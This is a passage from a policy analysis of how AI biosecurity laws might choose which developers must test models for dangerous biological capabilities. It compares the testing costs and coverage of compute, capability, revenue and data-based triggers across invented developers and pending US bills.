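| Laboratory trial | $1.9 million | 430% | 2.7% |

The last column slightly understates the burden on the large developer, whose models cost more to run. At the GPT-4.5 price for GAIA Level 3, the 100 runs alone would cost about $127,000, which is only 0.2% of $70 million.

The comparison is similar for older models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimates that training cost $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. The laboratory trial would have cost 38 times as much as training GPT-2, about as much as training GPT-3, and less than a twentieth as much as training GPT-4.

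These percentages exaggerate the burden because computing is only part of what a company spends. Red-teaming would cost the equivalent of about 7% of the startup's $2 million annual payroll, and the laboratory trial would cost the equivalent of nearly all of it.

### Do fixed costs favour large firms?

Opponents of wide coverage argue that a test costs about the same whoever pays for it, so a testing duty helps large companies by driving out small ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to the draft of SB 53 for a similar reason, to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

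On this budget, the argument holds for red-teaming and laboratory trials but is much weaker for question sets. A startup that can raise $440,000 for a training run can find another $14,000 for question sets, although a company that released five models a year would spend $70,000.

Many AI startups would not need to test at all. A company that builds a product on someone else's model, without training its own, is not a model developer, and a sensible law would exempt it. A startup that trains a small chatbot would run the question sets and usually stop there, because its model would score far below the experts. As small models improve, though, more of them will outscore the experts, including many that nobody would think of using for biology.

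Companies that train models on biological data are the most likely to need expensive tests. They are also the best equipped to run them, since they employ biologists and already measure how well their models perform. But hardly any ready-made misuse tests exist for biological design tools, so the first companies to need one might have to pay to develop it.

### Academic groups

University laboratories build many of these tools, often for very little. Training RFdiffusion took about $150 of computing, using Heim and Koessler's price for compute. A $136,000 red-teaming exercise would cost around 900 times that. This ratio overstates the difference because it leaves out salaries, and one researcher's monthly salary far exceeds $150. Even so, a university group would struggle to find $136,000 outside its grant. Rivera says researchers would need dedicated funding even to develop evaluations for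 biological design tools.

A group whose tool failed the test would also have to pay for managed access, which means renting servers, building the software that lets outsiders use the model, and keeping both running. Rivera expects academics to get no extra money or staff for this. They would also have to decide which applicants to trust, though molecular biologists have no special skill at checking strangers' backgrounds.

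The burden would also fall on other scientists. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, researchers complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had been unable to examine the code. The public version limited users to ten submissions a day. The letter warned that other groups might waste time and money rebuilding the model, as one group had already done with AlphaFold 2.

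Rivera proposes that the Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models, with different levels of access for different users. This looks like the right division of work, since those laboratories already have the computers and experience with classified research. Testing could follow the same principle. If a federal funder requires a university to test a tool before release, the funder can include the cost in the grant, but a startup has no grant to cover it.

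### The incentive not to test

These costs might lead developers to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan feared. If no rule requires testing, the startup saves $14,000 by not running the question sets, and it avoids the risk of a result that would lead to a $136,000 exercise or the loss of its product.

The obvious answer is to require the test and fine those who skip it. A developer who cares only about money will then test if

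chance of being caught × fine > cost of testing

A fine based on training cost, like the one in SB 1047, can be too small to make a startup test its model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's fines would have been up to 10% of the computing cost of training the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. That is a large fine for a $100 million model. If a capability law used the same formula, the startup's first fine could not exceed $44,000, and skipping the question sets would save it money on average unless the chance of being caught was above about 32%. A much larger fixed fine would help less than its size suggests, because a company with little money can close instead of paying.

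Raising the chance of being caught works better, and it costs little for open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, so a public authority can run the question sets itself. If it checked every new open-weight model, developers would gain nothing by remaining ignorant of what their models can do. The check would come too late to recall the model, but a developer who expected it would have a good reason to test first. For a model that stays on the company's servers, the authority would need a legal right of access.

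A law could also require a cheap test based on a fact the developer can't avoid knowing, such as the kind of data in the training set. The heavier duties would then depend on the result. Alternatively, the law could treat an untested model as covered until the developer uses the test to show that it isn't.

The draft of SB 53 had a similar weakness. It required the attorney general to report promptly to the legislature if developers that had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier might create a substantial catastrophic risk, but it did not require those developers to produce the evidence such a report would need.

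### Cheap tests first

Few small developers would have to pay for expensive tests if the law required them only for models that did worryingly well on cheap ones. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) recommends similar staging for studies of people working with AI, starting with simple interactive tasks and reserving more complex studies for some systems. Large developers already combine methods. For example, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI's framework pairs automated tests with deeper expert assessments.

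In the earlier example of 1,000 new models a year, a fairly accurate first test flags 54. Running the question sets on every model would cost $14 million, and red-teaming the 54 would cost another $7.3 million. Red-teaming all 1,000 would cost $136 million, over six times as much as the two steps together. If as many as seven models still looked dangerous after red-teaming, separate laboratory trials for them would add about $13 million.

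The staged scheme would cost an average of about $21,000 per model before any trials. Most developers would pay $14,000, but about 50 with harmless models would pay $150,000 because of false alarms. A flat fee of $21,000 per model would spread that expense across all developers. For the startup, the fee would be about 5% of the cost of its training run. For someone who fine-tuned an existing model over a weekend, it could be many times the cost of the work, so the scheme would need some exemption for minor modifications.

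The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) offers drug testing as a precedent, because companies test a drug in increasingly realistic conditions before they can sell it. But a drug company wants its product to do well at each stage, since success brings it closer to a sale, while an AI developer that wants to avoid further tests needs its model to do badly on the first one. That is a good reason to have someone other than the developer run the first test.

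### Using the original developer's results

A startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model could save more by relying on the original developer's tests. If those tests showed little biological skill and the startup fine-tuned the model only on legal contracts, repeating the tests would mostly waste money. The law could require developers of open-weight models to publish their test results in a standard form, much as one version of SB 1047 would have required them to share information about training compute.

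This works for tests of ability but much less well for tests of refusals, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. It also fails when the new training data are biological, as when other scientists fine-tuned Evo.

The original results also have to be worth relying on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the outcome of an uplift trial depends on who took part, how long they had and which tasks they attempted, and that people often apply the results without knowing where they stop being valid. A startup with no biologist is especially likely to make that mistake. The law would have to specify which changes to a model require a new test, so the startup does not have to judge for itself.

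### Safe harbours

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* proposes a safe harbour that would protect developers from liability if they submit their models to testing and deal with the risks it reveals. It also proposes requiring independent biological evaluations of any model that the US government buys or deploys. SecureBio carries out such evaluations, so it would probably gain work from both proposals, but the safe harbour directly addresses developers' incentive to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities.

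The safe harbour is worth most to companies with a lot to lose in court. A startup with $1 million in the bank could not pay the damages from a catastrophe anyway, so the offer may not persuade it to spend $136,000 on red-teaming. The purchasing rule would affect it only if it sold to the government.

A startup would get more from a safe harbour that settled whether the law applied to it. An authority could publish a cutoff score for an official question set, and a developer whose model scored below it could release the model without fear of a later penalty. This would remove most of the legal uncertainty for $14,000. The protection would have to end if the developer had rigged the test or later learned of a danger.

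Virginia is studying a voluntary version. A 2026 law told the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine a system in which expert bodies check models against safety benchmarks and award a seal of approval to those that comply. According to SecureBio, the seal would show customers that someone had vetted the model. A careful startup might want the seal, but because the system is voluntary, a developer who suspected its model would fail could choose not to apply.

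### Whether public testers could do the work

Small developers would pay little for testing if a public body did it, and that body could also keep the test questions secret. In the US, it could be CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

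The staged scheme for 1,000 models would cost $21 million a year, twice the budget of CAISI, which also has to test for cyber and other risks. Britain's institute could pay for it with about a quarter of its budget if it gave up other work. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that a draft US House bill in June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and set up a programme for public and private laboratories to evaluate AI systems together. That would be enough to pay for the scheme, but Congress would still have to provide the money after authorising it.

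The main shortage may be of skilled people rather than money. METR's author says that finding talented people, especially to run the operations, limits laboratory trials more than cost does. NPR quotes an estimate that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. On the assumptions above, red-teaming 54 models would take 4,320 specialist days, or about 20 people working full time, which seems achievable. It seems unrealistic to red-team all 1,000, which would take more than 360 people.

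CAISI is also poorly placed to take on a larger role. AP reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and that its officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Startups would struggle to plan for a test if its rules and past results were secret.

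Private evaluators could do some of the testing, but an evaluator that depends on a developer has a reason to please it. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing encourages it to stay on good terms with AI companies. A firm that relied on developers' fees would face more pressure. A public body could reduce that pressure by choosing the evaluator and paying it from a common fund.

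Even free testing would delay the startup's release. If it had to hold back its model for the 20 business days of a red-teaming exercise, it would spend about $160,000 on salaries, more than the exercise would cost. Some employees could do other work in the meantime, but a queue of several months could still put the company out of business. A fixed deadline like the one in OpenAI's plan would protect it. But if the testers were short of staff and missed the deadline, the startup could release an untested open-weight model, which nobody could then recall.

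## Combined triggers and which developers each would cover

Lawmakers can combine triggers to cover small hazardous models without making every small developer pay for tests. Several federal proposals already combine compute with company size. Adding biological capability is harder, because lawmakers must decide whether a developer's compute or revenue is a precondition for testing, a substitute for it or grounds for an exemption.

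### Five combinations

The simplest combination uses compute to decide which models to test and capability to decide which duties apply. A developer above 10^26 FLOP must test its model, and takes on the heavier duties only if the tests find dangerous capabilities. This is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler favour. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill that took the first half of this approach. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and directed the Department of Energy to start evaluating them within 90 days of enactment, in some cases with classified tests. The approach spares small developers the cost of testing, but it does not check their models for dangerous capabilities.

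A law can instead impose the duties on any model that meets either the compute threshold or the capability trigger. California's equivalent-capability clause and the EU's power of designation both work roughly like this, though they are based mainly on general performance. The compute threshold still covers a large model if a biology test misses its dangerous capabilities, and it allows the duties to begin before training ends. But harmless large models carry the full duties, and somebody has to test the small ones.

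Lehane's request on behalf of OpenAI comes closest to a capability trigger with an exemption for small firms. The exemption protects startups, even those with hazardous models. It also ties the duties to company size, which can change after a model is released. A company might publish an open-weight model while it is exempt and outgrow the exemption two years later, when it can no longer do much about the copies.

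Another option is to set a lower compute threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences, as Executive Order 14110 did at 10^23 operations. Developers can still work out before training whether a model would be covered, though training compute is a poor indicator of what a design tool can do.

The last combination increases a developer's duties as tests find more capability. Every developer runs a cheap test, those with a worrying score run further tests or file a report, and only those with strong evidence of dangerous capability must add safeguards. OpenAI already works this way internally with its High and Critical levels. A statute of this kind would not impose heavy duties on weak evidence, but developers could not know the full cost of compliance before training, and the regulator would have to define several levels when experts have trouble agreeing on one.

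### Five invented developers

The differences are easier to see with particular developers. The costs below use Heim and Koessler's price for computing.

- A large laboratory trains a language model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and spends several billion dollars a year on AI research. Its model gives novices serious help with hazardous biology.
- A coding startup spends $84 million of its investors' money on a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has little revenue, and it filtered biology out of the training data, so the model has no notable biological ability.
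- A chatbot startup is about to release the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, for about $350,000. The model outscores most virologists on question sets, but nobody has tested it further.
- A university group plans to release a protein-design tool trained with 10^21 FLOP, for about $700. Nobody knows whether an attacker could use it.
- A biotech firm with $80 million in annual revenue takes an open-weight model that somebody else trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It fine-tunes the model on pathogen data, mostly genetic sequences, with another 10^22 FLOP, for about $7,000. Expert red-teamers would find the result hazardous.

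In the table, "full" means the developer must test the model and guard against its misuse, and "test" means it must test the model but has no further duties if the result is good. The capability trigger uses a single question set where a suitable one exists. The size trigger is Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold of $1 billion in AI research spending.

The small-firm exemption applies to firms with less than $50 million in gross revenue, a figure from the Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft applied the revenue threshold to every "frontier developer", whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large ones.

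| Trigger | Large laboratory | Coding startup | Chatbot startup | University group | Biotech firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Full | Full | None | None | None |
| Capability | Full | Test | Full | Test, full if hazardous | Full |
| Company size | Full | None | None | None | None |
| Compute selects, capability decides | Full | Test | None | None | None |
| Compute or capability | Full | Full | Full | Test, full if hazardous | Full |
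| Capability, small firms exempt | Full | None | None | Test, full if hazardous | Full |
| Lower compute limit for biological models | Full | Full | None | None | None |
| Duties that grow with capability | Full | Test | More tests | Test, more if worrying | Full |

All eight rules cover the large laboratory. They disagree about everyone else.

### The coding startup

Three of the rules impose full duties on the harmless coding startup solely because of its compute. Red-teaming at $136,000 and a misuse filter at $400,000 would together cost only about 0.6% of what the company spent on the training run. Waiting 20 business days for the red-teamers could hurt it more if a competitor were about to release a similar product.

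If the law requires only a test, the company pays about $14,000 for question sets and has no further duties. Exempting the company would save that $14,000 but give up the evidence that its model is harmless. The exemption looks like a poor bargain at this scale, because a company that can spend $84 million on training can afford the question sets, and filtering training data does not always work as the developer hopes.

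The federal proposals also differ on this case. The Great American AI Act draft would have excluded the startup because of its low revenue. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would give it only the lightest duties.

### The chatbot startup

Five rules do not cover the chatbot startup. If its model can help novices with biological misuse, those rules miss a hazard, and no one can correct the omission once the weights are public. A regulator using compute alone could cover the model only by cutting the general threshold 200-fold, which would also cover every developer who spent $350,000 on a training run.

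The capability trigger and the "compute or capability" rule both impose full duties based on the question set. That may well be too strict. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, about eleven in twelve of those that failed a fairly accurate test were harmless. A company that had to withhold its only product on that evidence would have a legitimate complaint.

Duties that grow with capability handle this case best, because the high score triggers red-teaming before it triggers safeguards. But the red-teaming would cost $136,000, or 39% as much as the training run, so someone other than the developer would probably have to pay for it.

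The small-firm exemption does the most harm here because it would excuse small developers from a test that could identify a potentially hazardous model. A narrower exemption could excuse small firms from paying for the test while still requiring them to submit their models to it.

### The university group

Nobody knows what the university's tool can do, so it is unclear whether a rule that leaves it out misses a hazard or spares a harmless group. Moulange and colleagues warned in 2023 that proposals designed for large language models may work less well for biological design tools, which need less compute and often come from open-source projects. The table supports this warning, since none of the rules that start from compute covers the tool.

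The lower biological limit of 10^23 FLOP would not cover the tool, which used a hundredth of that amount. A limit of 10^21 FLOP would cover it, but five A100 processors can do that much arithmetic in little more than a week at their rated speed. That limit would still not cover RFdiffusion, whose training took about a fifth as much compute. A compute limit low enough to cover such tools would not filter out much.

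As written, the capability rules cover the group, but applying them requires a test that mostly doesn't exist yet for protein-design tools. The statute would therefore have to specify how to treat untested tools. If it treats them as hazardous, the group can't publish, and the law probably burdens hundreds of harmless projects to catch a few hazardous ones. If it treats them as harmless, the rule gives the same result as a compute threshold until somebody develops the test.

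The university group earns nothing from its tool, but the university itself might take in $2 billion a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. A rule that exempts developers with low gross revenue would therefore cover a doctoral student's $700 model and exempt the coding startup's $84 million one. Counting only revenue from AI would avoid that, but it would also exempt the biotech firm.

### The biotech firm

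The biotech firm's model is assumed to be hazardous, so every "none" in its column means a rule missed a hazardous model. The compute rules fail most thoroughly in this case, because they miss the model however the law counts compute.

If the law counts only the firm's own training, the data are primarily biological, as the lower limit requires, but the firm's 10^22 FLOP is only a tenth of that limit of 10^23. If the law adds the original developer's training, the total rises to about 3 × 10^25, far above the lower limit. But biological data then account for only about one part in 3,000 of the computation, so the model no longer counts as primarily biological, and the general threshold of 10^26 is more than three times the total. The European Commission's one-third rule would not make the firm the provider of a new model either.

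The biotech firm does know that it trained its model on pathogen data. A law could use the type of training data to decide which models must be tested, and their capability to decide which duties apply, without any compute threshold. The biotech firm would have to test its model, and so would the university if the law counted protein sequences generally. The law would not cover the chatbot startup, whose model learned virology from ordinary text.

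Such a rule would have to define the data narrowly. Epoch AI's survey found 1,196 biological models released since September 2024, most of which have nothing to do with pathogens. Screening all of them at $14,000 each would have cost about $17 million, even if suitable tests had existed.

### When the tests make mistakes

The table assumes that the tests correctly identify the large laboratory's model. Under that assumption, adding a compute threshold to a capability trigger seems to only burden the coding startup. The earlier example of 1,000 models a year, five of them hazardous, shows what changes when the tests make mistakes. Suppose the test is as accurate as before, and 20 of the models, including two of the hazardous ones, are above 10^26 FLOP.

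| Trigger | Models the law has to test to decide coverage | Hazardous models covered, out of 5 | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Compute selects, capability decides | 20 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Capability alone | 1,000 | 4.5 | 49.8 |
| Compute or capability | 980 | 4.7 | 66.9 |
| Capability, confirmed by a second test | 1,000, then 54 again | 4.1 | 2.5 |

Adding compute to the capability trigger covers one additional hazardous model every five years and puts 17 additional harmless models a year under full duties. That could be worth it for models as powerful as the large laboratory's, whose developers can afford the duties.

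The bigger choice is whether to test the 980 models below the compute threshold. A capability trigger finds 2.7 more hazardous models than selecting models by compute does. The extra question sets cost about $13.7 million, or $5 million per additional hazardous model, and about 18 harmless developers get full duties for each of those models found. If red-teamers check every model that fails, the cost rises to roughly $9 million per additional hazardous model, but fewer than three harmless developers a year get full duties. That last figure optimistically assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated.

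These results depend heavily on how many of the five hazardous models used less than 10^26 FLOP. If all five were above that threshold, testing the other 980 models would find no hazardous models and produce about 49 false alarms. If all five were below it, using compute to select models would miss them all. The number of hazardous models below the threshold should rise as algorithms improve, so a compute filter that is reasonable this year could be a poor one in 2030.

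### The SAFE AI and MONITOR bills

Two new bills in Congress would go further than the FRONTIER Act. Both would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The other is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

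The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, and would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. MONITOR would rely on independent organisations for testing but require approval before any release, which makes it a licensing system. By contrast, the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

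The public descriptions of the SAFE AI Act and MONITOR are vague about which models each bill would cover. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says that the SAFE AI Act would apply to "frontier artificial intelligence" but gives no figure for compute, revenue or capability. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as covering "advanced AI models" and give no figure for either bill.

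Both descriptions suggest models near the general state of the art. If the drafters define the state of the art by compute, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do with 10^26 operations, neither bill would cover the chatbot startup, the university group or the biotech firm. A definition based on general capability would probably exclude these developers too, because a model can be excellent at virology and far behind the leading models at everything else. Either bill could cover a small biological model only if the definition named biological abilities or the regulator could designate individual models.

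The duties also seem better suited to large companies. A government evaluator could work full time inside a laboratory with thousands of employees, but posting one to a ten-person startup would make little sense. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called for independent monitors to become "a requirement of all companies", but he was discussing a suggestion from the biggest AI companies, so he may not have meant startups.

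If MONITOR did cover small models, its approval step would suit open-weight releases better than most of the alternatives, because it comes before anyone can download the weights. The chatbot startup would also have to wait behind other applicants for approval. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule might not help much with biological misuse. It would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That seems meant for autonomous agents and may not cover cases where a person follows a chatbot's advice.

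Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls about fivefold in that time. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP when the bill passes would take about 2 × 10^25 when the duties begin, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 would already be too high to cover every model with that ability.

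The definitions could still change. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were seeking advice on the SAFE AI Act's text. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers.

### Other proposals

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a powerful AI system after a serious incident. The bill would cover a system only if training it took more than $100 million of computing and a company that provides it to customers made $500 million or more from it in the previous year. Read literally, the bill would not cover even the large laboratory's model when it first came out, because a new model has no earnings from the year before.

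Proposals specific to biology tend to separate the problem into parts. In its chapter on prevention, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), an August report from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes separate recommendations on general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools, and DNA synthesis and laboratories. It also includes an appendix on legislative proposals about biosecurity and AI. Separate rules would suit the five developers better than one threshold. The university's tool and the chatbot startup's model need different tests, and the biotech firm's data may be easier to identify than its compute.

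Another Belfer Center paper warns that overreaching rules could slow American biomedical and AI research and that weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse. It recommends that licensed private auditors enforce biosecurity safeguards, but only for frontier models. That would cover the large laboratory but leave the chatbot startup, the university group and the biotech firm to another rule.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, avoided choosing a trigger by placing the duty on the government. According to Potomac Officers Club's *Senate Bills Seek to Explore and Address AI-Enabled Biosecurity Threats*, it would have the US health department assess whether advances such as open-source models could help someone develop new pathogens or biological weapons. Developers would pay nothing, and the department could assess small models as well as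 large ones. Its findings could help Congress choose a capability trigger, but the assessment alone would not stop the chatbot startup from releasing its weights.
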